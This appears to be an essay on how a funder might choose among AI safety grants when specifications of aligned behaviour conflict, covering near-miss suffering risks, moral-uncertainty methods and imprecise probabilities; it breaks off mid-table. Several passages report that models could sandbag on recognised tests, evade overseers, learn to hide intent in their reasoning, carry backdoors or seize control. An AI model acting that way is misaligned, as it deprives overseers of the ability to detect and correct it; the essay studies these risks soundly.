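- In SignFlip, a superintelligent system contains a perfect account of human values, but an error turns a plus into a minus. The system then works to bring about whatever humans consider worst. The more accurate the account of human values, the worse the result.
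- In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates an enormous number of minds with severe depression or other mental illnesses.

A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would kill everyone, but it would not aim to create suffering for its own sake. People whose main concern is preventing suffering could therefore consider a near miss, in which a system's goals are almost right, worse than extinction. Gloor says extinction isn't their main reason for worrying about AI.

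The SignFlip case is a particular problem for them. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Building a concern for suffering into the system could then remove at most that millionth, but if the sign flipped, the system would produce the maximum possible suffering. The expected harm therefore exceeds the expected benefit once the chance of a flip is above about one in a million. Someone who cared only about happiness would run much less risk from the same error, because the default future contains so little happiness to lose. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't firmly conclude whether people should avoid specifying a concern for suffering.

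He also compares alignment research with the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. Without alignment research there would be almost no risk of a near miss, because nobody would have aimed the system at human values. Perfect research would also remove the risk. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls. More funding for alignment research therefore raises the risk if the field has yet to reach the peak and lowers it if the field is past it, but nobody has measured where the field stands.

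A system that does exactly what its builders intended could still cause terrible suffering if their goal is bad. Gloor imagines a superintelligence whose builders want to punish their enemies, or one that gives no weight to the suffering of animals and other nonhuman minds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a July 2026 paper, similarly argues that technically aligning powerful systems with society's current values could lock in present moral failings.

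Tomasik himself gives the main reason to doubt that near misses are worse overall. An indifferent system might also cause suffering on a huge scale as a side effect, for instance by running detailed simulations of animals and people for research, and nothing in its goals would restrain it. A system with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst agonies. It might also misunderstand sentience and so create fewer beings that can suffer. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

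The worst cases also require a very specific failure, such as a flipped sign, which independent teams could check for in each other's work. These cases still matter to someone who multiplies small probabilities by enormous stakes. But a funder who rejects such calculations as an argument for AI safety spending can't consistently use them to argue against it.

Gloor recommends shifting research toward "fail-safe" measures, which limit how bad the outcome is if control fails. For example, a system might have a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. Researchers could also work first on the problems that would cause the worst near misses, so that partial progress is less dangerous. Gloor acknowledges that the backup goal would need criteria that people with different values could accept, and would have to take over at the right moment.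 Tomasik agrees that research on avoiding near misses probably does more good than simply raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

So a funder whose priority is suffering still has reason to fund AI safety. Others who share that priority think alignment work is probably beneficial on balance, and more so with precautions of this kind. But the funder can't assume that anything that makes extinction less likely is an improvement. Astronomical suffering is the disaster that most moral views come closest to agreeing on. It is worse than extinction, and most safety spending isn't specifically meant to prevent it.

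### Shared fears and conflicting projects

Even if a funder sets both challenges aside and treats extinction and loss of control as disasters under every specification she takes seriously, she still has to decide what to fund. People who fear the same disaster can want very different things done about it.

Some rival specifications disagree about priorities. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from AI seriously, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to giving artificial general intelligence outsized attention when existing models already need urgent governance. A donor could share the group's concern about long-term risks and still disagree with it about what to fund.

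Delay is more divisive. Barnett's species preservationist and his defender of present people both want aligned AI. The preservationist would put off a cure for ageing by a hundred years, and let billions of people die, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The defender of present people would find this appalling. Barnett, drawing on an earlier model by Charles Jones, suggests that a long delay probably harms people now alive unless the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is at least one in three. That threshold is rather shaky, because Jones's model supports far more caution if extra wealth loses its value faster as people get richer, though less so if AI also helps them live longer. Even so, the preservationist and the defender would disagree about a campaign for a pause across a wide range of risk levels.

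A project can also make one disaster less likely and another more likely, as the programme in the dictatorship example does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this is true of much alignment research. They consider a future system more powerful than all of humanity. If it is misaligned, it has a reason to take control, because power is useful for almost any goal. But a would-be dictator needs alignment to succeed, because he can't do much with a system that ignores him.

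Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off depends on the method. They allow that some approaches to alignment might not make misuse easier, but they think many current techniques plausibly do. They recommend more work on making systems robust, on controlling systems whose goals may be bad, and above all on governance. A funder who fears takeover and dictatorship equally could accept all of this and still have trouble justifying an ordinary grant for making models follow instructions.

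Jha and colleagues find similar conflicts in everyday research. In three of their cases, the ideals of task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance conflict with one another.

The first concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Reducing them makes a model more reliable and limits the spread of misinformation, so it serves the first two ideals. Someone worried about takeover may object because a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable, but they might welcome the improvement if it came with specific safeguards.

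Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, raises a similar problem. Better awareness may prevent some harms that come from incompetence, but it may also help a misaligned model to work around its overseers or to perform badly on purpose on tests it recognises. Jha and colleagues add that researchers could raise it by accident. To stop a model from flattering users with delusional theories, for example, they might give it better access to the facts, which would also improve its grasp of its own situation.

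The last case involves the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Training a model to keep this text inoffensive improves the behaviour users can see, but it may leave the underlying problem in place and teach the model to conceal it. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 warning from OpenAI researchers that a model can learn "to hide its intent". For someone who fears takeover, this concealment is worse than an offensive remark, because developers lose a chance to catch the problem by reading the reasoning.

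Jha and colleagues describe how these conflicts could arise but don't measure how serious they are. They list as open questions how much reducing hallucinations adds to the abilities a model needs for deception, and whether greater situational awareness goes with a greater ability to cheat on safety tests. If both links turned out to be very weak, the first two cases would matter much less to a funder.

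### When the ideals converge

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals conflict only occasionally and are complementary in practice, so there is "good enough" convergence for people to get on with the work. They accept that some projects serve several ideals at once. For example, filtering training data can remove both material that worries people for social reasons and material that would make a takeover easier, with little loss of the abilities that users want. Similarly, a third-party evaluator might catch a system working against human interests, a hidden backdoor left by an unscrupulous developer, or a product that its maker is releasing too early.

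But Jha and colleagues don't accept that the ideals are broadly complementary. Even evaluations can test for very different things. An official who wants to protect the public from discrimination might be given a test of whether a model can copy itself to other machines, while one who fears takeover might be given an audit of demographic bias. Both could report that an outside body had evaluated the model without having learned what they needed to know. Jha and colleagues say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary needs to argue for it, and that they haven't found such an argument in the published literature.

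This is a fair reply to a claim about the whole field. Their own cases don't show that conflict is the norm either, because nobody has counted how many projects fall on each side. But even if the field doesn't converge, a funder only needs one affordable project that is good under every specification on her list. She can make that more likely through the terms of the grant, for example by requiring the evaluator to test for both self-copying and demographic bias. This would cost more than either test alone, but it would answer the objection about evaluations that look for the wrong thing.

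### The funder's table

A hypothetical funder has one grant to give and three options. The first is reliability research, which aims to make AI systems follow instructions better and make up fewer facts. The second is outside testing, where an independent body checks AI systems for a wide range of dangers before release. The third is a health programme with a proven record of saving lives. The funder takes the three ideals seriously and has turned each into a specification precise enough to score the options. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

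| Option | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability research | 10 | 2 | −4 |
| Outside testing | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Proven health programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The health programme's scores are zero because it is the baseline, not because it is worthless. Each of the other numbers shows how much better or worse an option is than spending the same money on health. For example, the 3 for outside testing means that, under task reliability, testing is three points better than saving the lives the health programme would save. Each number is an expected value, so it already accounts for the chance that a project fails.

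The scores for reliability research follow the same pattern as the hallucination case. The research scores very well under task reliability, because that specification requires better performance. It scores slightly better than the health programme under social judiciousness, because less misinformation benefits society. It scores worse than the health programme under takeover avoidance, because it makes systems more capable without making them easier to control.

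Outside testing scores above zero in every column, so it dominates the health programme. If these are all the specifications the funder takes seriously, she has no reason to choose the health programme over testing. She doesn't have to decide which specification is correct or how likely each one is. Nor does she need to know whether a point in one column is worth as much as a point in another, because dominance compares options only within a column.

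Reliability research is better than the health programme under the first two specifications but worse under the third, so neither dominates the other. The two safety options, reliability research and testing, don't dominate each other either. Reliability research is seven points better than testing under task reliability, but four points worse under social judiciousness and six points worse under takeover avoidance.

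Testing could easily stop dominating the health programme. If the testers looked only for demographic bias, testing's score of 2 under takeover avoidance could fall below zero. Adding a fourth specification could have the same effect. A total utilitarian who thinks, like Barnett, that preventing takeover is about neutral might see little value in outside testing. Since the health programme does at least some good, testing would then have a negative score in that column. A funder who relies on dominance therefore has to be careful about which specifications she leaves out. The more she includes, the less likely any option is to be at least as good as another under all of them.

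Given the values in the table, dominance justifies some safety spending, because outside testing does better than the health programme under every specification. But dominance doesn't determine which kind of safety work the funder should choose. If she mainly wants AI systems that do their jobs, reliability research looks very attractive with its score of 10, but if she fears a takeover, she would rather fund the health programme than that research. To choose between the two safety options, she has to decide how much weight to give each specification.

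## How can a funder weigh specifications that disagree?

The funder still has to choose between reliability research, which scores 10, 2 and −4 under task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, and outside testing, which scores 3, 6 and 2. Philosophers study this kind of choice as moral uncertainty. Someone torn between utilitarianism and a theory of strict rights has to act before she knows which is correct, much as the funder has to award her grant. The philosophers' methods also work for specifications, because they require only a ranking or score for each option under each specification, and a weight for each specification. The weights add up to 1 and express the funder's confidence in each specification. The scores above and the weights below are invented for illustration.

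### Following the most probable specification

The simplest method is to follow the specification most likely to be correct. Edward Gracely proposed this for moral theories in 1996, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls it My Favorite Theory. If the funder gives task reliability a weight of 0.4 and the other two specifications 0.3 each, she funds reliability research. Like dominance, this method doesn't require her to compare points in different columns.

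However, the answer depends on how she counts specifications. Suppose she notices that task reliability covers two slightly different views, one more concerned with made-up facts and the other with ignored instructions. Both rank reliability research first, and she gives each a weight of 0.2. Social judiciousness and takeover avoidance are now her joint favourites at 0.3 each, and both rank testing first. Her recommendation has switched from reliability research to testing, although she is as confident as before in the general idea of task reliability.

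Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, would count two theories as one if you are certain they will never recommend different things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this makes the problem worse, because nearly any two versions of a theory differ in some rare case. They imagine someone with 2% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under the method she has to follow utilitarianism, even when all 98 versions favour the same alternative. Specifications of aligned behaviour come in at least as many variants, so a funder who used this method could end up following a specification she is almost certain is wrong.

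She could instead choose the option most likely to be right by adding up the weights of the specifications that rank each option first. Testing ranks first under specifications with a combined weight of 0.6, so she would choose it however finely she divides those specifications. But this rule ignores how much is at stake, so she would still choose testing if reliability research scored 1,000 under task reliability.

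Neither rule can choose a compromise. Suppose a third safety option, a joint project that improves reliability and pays for some outside tests, scores 8, 5 and 1. Both rules reject it, even though it is second best and close to the best under every specification. *Moral Uncertainty* has a starker case, in which Susan must divide a medicine between a human and a chimpanzee and thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Giving all the medicine to one patient may be extremely wrong. Splitting it is slightly wrong on either view, but seems the sensible choice.

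### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend treating uncertainty about morality like any other uncertainty. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of a theory's support for an option. The funder multiplies each score by the weight of its specification, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

With equal weights, reliability research scores 2.67 and testing scores 3.67. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, reliability research scores 3.4 and testing scores 3.6, so she funds testing even though her most probable specification favours reliability research. The joint project would score higher than either, with 4.67 under equal weights and 5 under the unequal weights.

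Her choice between the original two options depends on w, the weight she gives to task reliability. If she splits the remaining weight equally, reliability research scores 11w − 1 and testing scores 4 − w. The scores are equal when w is 5/12, or about 42%. She should fund reliability research if w is higher than that.

The argument for this method is that the subject of an uncertainty shouldn't affect how we handle it. The thousandth decimal digit of π is either necessarily a 7 or necessarily not, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. Similarly, someone who wonders whether chickens are persons, and thus wrong to eat, may not know whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what makes a creature a person. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat one.

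These analogies are convincing only if there is a correct specification to find. If the specification is disputed or indeterminate, a funder could still use the formula to give each party a say in proportion to its support, but she would have to defend that as a fair procedure.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) question whether a moral theory should have the same weight for every option. They describe a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. They argue that if the robot lacks the computing power to predict how many people will need the insulin, it should give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating that option. Surveys that ask people about simplified dilemmas will miss such details.

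The adjustment can make the robot choose an option that scores lower under every theory. In one version, saving the insulin scores higher than saving the patient under both theories, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. The weights for the insulin stay at 0.6 and 0.4, giving it a total of 2.2, but the weights for the patient become 0.13 and 0.87, giving the patient 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. If this is acceptable, the funder can't assume that an option that does better under every specification is the better choice.

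Szabo and Modgil think it is acceptable, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But their result depends on where each scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its ranking and the gap between them unchanged, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0. A funder can avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed and including doubts about a project's consequences in its scores, as the funder's table already does.

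### Putting the scores on one scale

A more serious problem with expected choiceworthiness is that its ranking can depend on the units chosen for each column. Adding a constant to every score in a column doesn't affect the ranking, since each option gains the same amount, but multiplying a column can. If the funder doubles the task-reliability scores, the equal-weight totals become 6 for reliability research and 4.67 for testing, which reverses her choice. Task reliability itself gives her no reason to use scores of 10 and 3 rather than 20 and 6. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, counting a task-reliability point as worth 8% more than a point in the other columns would change the result.

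Critics of the method, including Gracely and Gustafsson, deny that such comparisons between theories are possible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think they often are, and that there is a principled way to put theories on a common scale even when they aren't.

Some proposals rescale the scores according to their spread, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The funder can rescale each column so that all columns have the same gap between their best and worst scores, or the same standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The table below applies these proposals to her three original options. It shows how much weight task reliability would need before reliability research beat testing, with the remaining weight split equally.

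| Scale | Weight task reliability needs |
|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 42% |
| Task-reliability scores doubled | 26% |
| Equal range, all three options | 54% |
| Equal standard deviation, all three options | 55% |
| Equal range or standard deviation, without the health programme | 50% |
| Equal range, with a terrible fourth proposal | 36% |

The fourth proposal scores 0, 0 and −50. No one would fund it, but it widens the range of the takeover column so much that the six-point gap between testing and reliability research shrinks to almost nothing. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, adding it would lead the funder to switch from testing to reliability research.

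Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the example of a grant-maker who receives an application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals to illustrate the problem. They suggest measuring the spread only across options that no other option dominates. This removes both the terrible proposal and the health programme, leaving two options. Each column then has only one gap between scores, and the method makes these gaps equal across columns. So the funder picks the option with more weight behind it, regardless of the sizes of the original scores.

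Each normalisation depends on a judgement about what is at stake. Giving every specification an equal range treats this grant as equally important under each one. Someone who fears takeover would reject that if the rival specification were mainly about typing errors. Some versions avoid this problem by measuring the spread across all possible options, but they require a view on which options are possible.

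The funder might do better to look for something that has value under every specification, perhaps the health programme. If she thinks a life saved counts equally under all three, she can convert each score into lives and compare them directly. That is also a judgement, but she can explain it to an applicant more easily than a standard deviation.

### Bargaining between specifications

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that needs no common scale. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Each party has a disagreement point d, the score it would get if the talks failed. The funder takes each option's gain over that point, raises it to the power of the specification's weight, and multiplies the results:

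(s₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (s₂ − d₂)^w₂ × (s₃ − d₃)^w₃

The funder chooses the option with the largest product among those that leave no party below its disagreement point. Doubling a column's scores and its disagreement point multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

If failed talks mean that the money goes to the health programme, each disagreement point is zero. Reliability research is then ruled out because it scores −4 under takeover avoidance, and testing wins. But no talks actually take place, so there is no fact about how they would fail. The funder could instead use the worst score in each column among the two safety options, which gives 3, 2 and −4. Each option then brings at least one party no gain, so both products are zero. But the method also allows lotteries, and here it recommends one in which the chance of funding reliability research equals the weight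 of task reliability. With equal weights, changing the assumption about failed talks therefore lowers testing's chance of being funded from certainty to two in three.

The health programme is the more natural disagreement point, but using it gives every party a veto. Even if takeover avoidance had a weight of only 1%, the parties could not all accept a lottery between the two safety options that gave reliability research more than a one-in-three chance.

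The result also depends on which decisions the funder considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between donating to prevent extinction and donating to help homeless people. She is equally confident in two theories. Under the first, the donation matters far more than the killing, and under the second, the killing matters far more than the donation. If Jenny takes the choices separately, the method leads her to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, a good compromise is to let the two die and donate to prevent extinction, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. A foundation that awards grants one by one could therefore reach different decisions from one that awards the same grants in a single round.

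In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

### A parliament of specifications

Bostrom (2009) suggested a looser approach, the parliamentary model, which he developed with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, then doing what that parliament would decide. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and admitted it was under-determined.

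The funder can see how under-determined the method is by applying it. With 100 delegates, task reliability has 40 and the other two specifications have 30 each. Under majority rule, testing beats both reliability research and the joint project by 60 votes to 40.

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates voted for their favourites, reliability research would have a 40% chance and testing 60%. The expected scores would be 5.8 under task reliability, 4.4 under social judiciousness and −0.4 under takeover avoidance. The joint project scores 8, 5 and 1, which is better for everyone, so the delegates have reason to agree to vote for it, though the deal holds only if they keep their promises. The same parliament therefore funds different projects under different voting rules.

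Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament that acts only with a high level of agreement. Its members are AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, to stop a persuasive philosophical argument from leading a powerful system to abandon its values. If the funder required every delegate to prefer a grant over the health programme, testing and the joint project would pass and reliability research would not. Dale and Saad accept deadlock because people can later correct a failure to act, but it is less safe for a funder, since companies will go on developing AI while her delegates disagree.

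### When one specification swamps the rest

Suppose the funder is 98% confident in task reliability and gives each of the other specifications 1%. On the original scores, reliability research wins easily. But someone who worries about takeover might say that losing control of the future is so bad that the takeover-avoidance scores should be a thousand times larger. Testing would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 23, against about −30 for reliability research. A specification that the funder thinks is almost certainly wrong would determine the choice, as it would with any multiplier above about 114.

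Philosophers call this fanaticism too, though here the small probability is that of a moral theory rather than an outcome. Szabo and Modgil note that maximising expected choiceworthiness is known to be vulnerable to it.

The funder could apply several limits, each with a drawback. Equalising the ranges brings her back to reliability research, but only by removing the extra weight given to takeover, and the specification may be right that takeover is worse than the other failures. Bargaining doesn't depend on the size of a column's units, but its vetoes can still give an improbable specification a lot of influence. A forum summary, *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, claims only that bargaining seems "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism. The funder could also ignore any specification with a weight below, say, 2%, but then she could make any view disappear by dividing it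 into enough versions, which is the old problem of counting specifications.

A 1% chance is not tiny, though. People insure their houses against less likely disasters, and a funder who really does give takeover avoidance a 1% chance has some reason to take it into account. The factor of a thousand deserves more suspicion than the 1%, because it comes from comparing scales that she may have no good way to compare. The stakes can also be enormous on both sides. Under a specification focused on suffering, alignment research might get a huge negative score because of the risk of near misses. The funder's decision would then depend on which of two huge and very uncertain numbers was larger.

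### Choosing the safer assumption

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) recommends that when evidence can't settle a question, researchers choose assumptions that make false positives less likely, other things being equal. A false positive here means trusting an alignment method that fails. Worley expects artificial general intelligence to lead either to great benefits or to an existential catastrophe, with little in between, so a false positive would bring an astronomical loss, while rejecting a method that would have worked would delay the benefits.

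Worley first applies his approach to the question of whether moral facts exist. An AI system that assumes they do might adopt a false principle and override people's wishes. For example, Alice wants to be the only one eating cake and Bob wants to be the only one eating pie. A system that treats the Golden Rule as a moral fact concludes that neither should eat, since each would deny the dessert to others. A system that assumes there are no moral facts does less damage if it is wrong, because human values may reflect the facts anyway. Worley recommends moral scepticism, which leaves the question open and lets the system change its position.

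The second application is to whether such a system will be conscious. Worley recommends assuming that it will be, even though this carries a higher risk of false positives. The risk is higher because methods that engage with a system's understanding of the world would fail if it had no mind, while methods that work on its algorithms and behaviour don't depend on its having one. But he argues that methods that work on algorithms and behaviour are unlikely to succeed, because developers who select for a measurable sign of alignment tend to get the sign without the alignment.

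So his final advice is the opposite of what the rule about false positives implies, because he thinks one approach is much more likely to work. The rule was supposed to make such judgements about probability less important. This judgement is also doubtful, since developers who tried to reason with a conscious system would still need some sign that they had succeeded.

The asymmetry depends on what happens after a method is rejected. To take invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm and a delay does 10. A developer should then use a method only if it is at least 99% likely to work. Now suppose that rejecting it leaves a 30% chance that a less careful rival causes a catastrophe anyway. The expected harm from rejection rises to 310 units, so the developer should still be cautious, but much less so, and use the method if it is at least 69% likely to work.

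The asymmetry is weaker still for a funder. Paying for research that fails wastes a grant, but it leads to catastrophe only if someone later relies on the result. Rejecting research that would have worked could leave developers with nothing better to use. Worley's argument therefore gives the funder more reason to pay for checks on alignment methods than to reject uncertain research, which in the funder's example favours outside testing.

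But what counts as a false positive depends on the specification the testers use. Worley's premise that outcomes are either wonderful or catastrophic also fits takeover avoidance better than social judiciousness, because an AI system that acts injudiciously can do a great deal of moderate harm without causing a catastrophe. A funder who adopts his rule is therefore already giving some specifications more weight than others.

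## What follows if the probabilities are imprecise?

Every calculation so far has used a single invented number for each probability and each weight. A funder who needs real numbers may have no good basis for choosing between a 30% and a 60% chance that a project succeeds, and may pick one only because the formula requires a number.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty by comparing advanced AI with medicine. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, so the main question about a new drug is how often it harms the liver, and trials can help answer that. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, even of the familiar kinds. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of yet, which is a separate problem.

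Carpenter and colleagues want to borrow a method from terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack, a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, one group would write similar scenarios, and underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers assume the bomb has gone off and estimate only their losses. Estimating the probability of an attack is harder, and underwriters might well disagree widely about the probabilities of the AI scenarios.

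### From a refusal to a range

Someone who won't give a single probability that a project will succeed usually still knows something about its chances. She may be confident that the probability is above 10% but well short of certainty. Statisticians represent this with a set of probability functions. One function might give the project a 25% chance, another 70%, and others everything in between. She doesn't assign probabilities to the functions themselves, because she could then average them into a single probability.

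Such a range can come from missing data, as in election polls. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes polling data from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If you assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. To report 54.4%, a pollster has to assume that they are like those who did. A weaker assumption, that the two groups differ by no more than a certain amount, narrows the range without reducing it to a single number. Polling more people in the same way doesn't help, because most of them won't answer either.

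Manski calls the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He and Dominitz discuss missing data and whether AI systems will handle it better than people do, but they don't assess spending on AI safety. Still, one of their main examples of missing data is the result of the option nobody chose. A funder lacks the same kind of data because she will never see what would have happened without her grant.

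A funder who has no idea how likely each outcome is might treat them all as equally likely. The probability that testing works then depends on how she lists the outcomes. If she lists only "testing works" and "testing backfires", it has a 50% chance of working. If she splits the second outcome by whether the testers missed something or the company hid something, the chance falls to a third. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, makes the same point with an investor who gives equal weight to three economic scenarios. If she splits one scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and again weights all the scenarios equally, the shares she should buy change.

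### Rules for choosing with a range

Let M be the set of probability functions, and let E(A) be the expected value of option A under one function in M. At least five decision rules are in use.

- Maximality prefers A to B only if E(A) is higher than E(B) under every function in M. The funder may choose any option to which she prefers no other.
- E-admissibility permits A only if at least one function in M makes A the best option, or joint best.
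- Maximin over the set finds the lowest value of E(A) for each option and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.
- The Hurwicz rule scores each option as α × (lowest E(A)) + (1 − α) × (highest E(A)) and picks the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case.
- Minimax regret works out how far E(A) falls short of the best option's expected value under each function. The largest shortfall is the option's maximum regret, and the rule picks the option with the smallest.

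In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) traces maximality to Peter Walley, E-admissibility to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi, and maximin over a set to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, because he thought Wald's maximin rule was too pessimistic. Charles Manski introduced minimax regret to the study of policy choice in 2004.

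Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. With three or more they can differ, as Troffaes shows with bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A third pays 2.35 either way. Whatever the chance of heads, at least one of the first two bets has a higher expected value than the third, so E-admissibility forbids the third. Maximality permits it, because neither of the others has a higher expected value across the whole range. Maximin requires it, because its worst-case expected value is the highest of the three.

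Troffaes thinks this counts against maximality. Someone who takes the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% has an expected value of 2.4 however the coin is weighted, so she need not settle for 2.35.

### A grant that might backfire

Suppose the funder is considering a grant for outside testing and, to keep things simple, is using a single specification. The numbers are again invented for illustration. Testing is worth +8 if it works. If it backfires, because a clean result gives a company false assurance and it releases a dangerous system, it is worth −4. Not funding is worth 0. With p as the probability that testing works, the grant's expected value is

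8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4

which is positive if p is above one third. The funder is prepared to say only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.7, so the expected value lies between −1 and 4.4.

| Rule | Fund testing | Don't fund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 0.5 | Expected value 2 | 0 | Fund |
| Maximality | Between −1 and 4.4 | 0 | Either |
| E-admissibility | Best if p is above 1/3 | Best if p is below 1/3 | Either |
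| Maximin over the set | Worst case −1 | 0 | Don't fund |
| Minimax regret | Maximum regret 1 | Maximum regret 4.4 | Fund |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 1.7 | 0 | Fund |

If the funder pays for testing, her regret is greatest when p is 0.25, where she would have been 1 point better off doing nothing. Her regret from not funding peaks at 4.4 points, when p is 0.7. Under the Hurwicz rule, with weight α on the worst case, she funds testing if 4.4(1 − α) − α is positive, which means α is below about 0.81.

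Maximality can permit either choice without the two being equally good. As with incommensurable grants, a slight improvement wouldn't settle the choice. If every value rose by 0.1, the range would still run from −0.9 to 4.5. But here the cause is missing evidence rather than a conflict of values.

All of these rules would recommend funding if the lower end of the range were 0.34 instead of 0.25. So people who disagree about p only have to decide whether any value below one third is still credible, which is much easier than agreeing on a figure.

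### Which rule should a funder use?

Dominitz and Manski describe a two-step procedure. The decision maker first discards every option that another option dominates, then picks one of those that remain. Almost all researchers agree about the first step but not the second, and Dominitz and Manski say decision theory has no single best way to take the second. They list expected value with a subjective probability, maximin and minimax regret as reasonable ways to proceed, without claiming that any is more intelligent than the others. For the testing grant, the first step discards nothing because testing is better if it works and worse if it backfires. The choice therefore depends entirely on the second step.

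Maximin is the least attractive rule here. It depends only on the worst case, so it would still rule out the grant if p ranged from 0.25 to 0.99. A funder who applied it consistently would turn down any project that might do slightly more harm than good in expectation, which probably includes most research.

Minimax regret does better. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, explains it by imagining a policymaker who has to compensate people for their losses if she chooses wrongly. Maximum regret is the largest bill she could face. That bill is 4.4 if she doesn't fund the work and 1 if she does, so minimax regret favours funding.

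However, minimax regret still relies on something like a best guess. With two options and a single unknown probability, it always gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the range, here 0.475. If the range were 0.1 to 0.5, the midpoint would be 0.3 and the rule would reject the grant. The rule also depends heavily on the top of the range, which determines the regret from not funding. Opocher notes that critics often object to minimax methods because the worst cases behind them can be implausible, and suggests that researchers could recalculate the worst case once they have some data. If the top figure of 0.7 came from the testers' own application, the funder should scrutinise it. She can lower it to about 0.42 without changing her decision.

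Adding an option that minimax regret would not choose can also change which option it recommends. Denœux gives an example with four shares and three economic scenarios. The best share has a maximum regret of 26, and the runner-up has 27. He then adds another share that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the other two. Its maximum regret is 49, so the rule does not select it. But it raises the best available payoff in the scenario where it pays 100, which increases the first share's maximum regret to 30. The runner-up's stays at 27, so the rule now recommends the runner-up. In the same way, a grant application with no chance of being funded could change which of two stronger applications wins, if one of its possible outcomes is extremely good.

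The Hurwicz rule doesn't have this defect. Denœux cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz about choice under complete ignorance. It shows that if adding options never reverses a choice, and a few other mild conditions hold, then only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter. This favours the Hurwicz rule, but the theorem gives no help in choosing α. Two funders with identical evidence could set α at 0.5 and 0.9 and reach opposite decisions about the testing grant.

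The width of the range matters more than the choice between these rules. If the funder insisted, without evidence, that p was at least 0.4, the lowest expected value would be 0.8, and she would think she had a conclusive case. Manski calls a firm conclusion without a credible basis "incredible certitude". Dominitz and Manski warn that someone who considers too few possibilities will wrongly discard options as dominated. They use "nihilist" for the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information and treating almost anything as possible. With p anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected value runs from −4 to 8, and maximality would again permit either choice, even if a pilot study had gone well. Dominitz and Manski admit that telling people to be "credible" or "realistic" only moves the vagueness somewhere else.

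### Imprecise weights on specifications

The funder may be just as unsure how much weight each specification deserves. With the original scores and the remaining weight split equally, reliability research and outside testing broke even when the weight on task reliability was 5/12, or about 0.42. Suppose she can only place the weight on task reliability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. The range might reflect her own doubt, or one trustee might favour 0.3 and another 0.6.

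| Option | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 |
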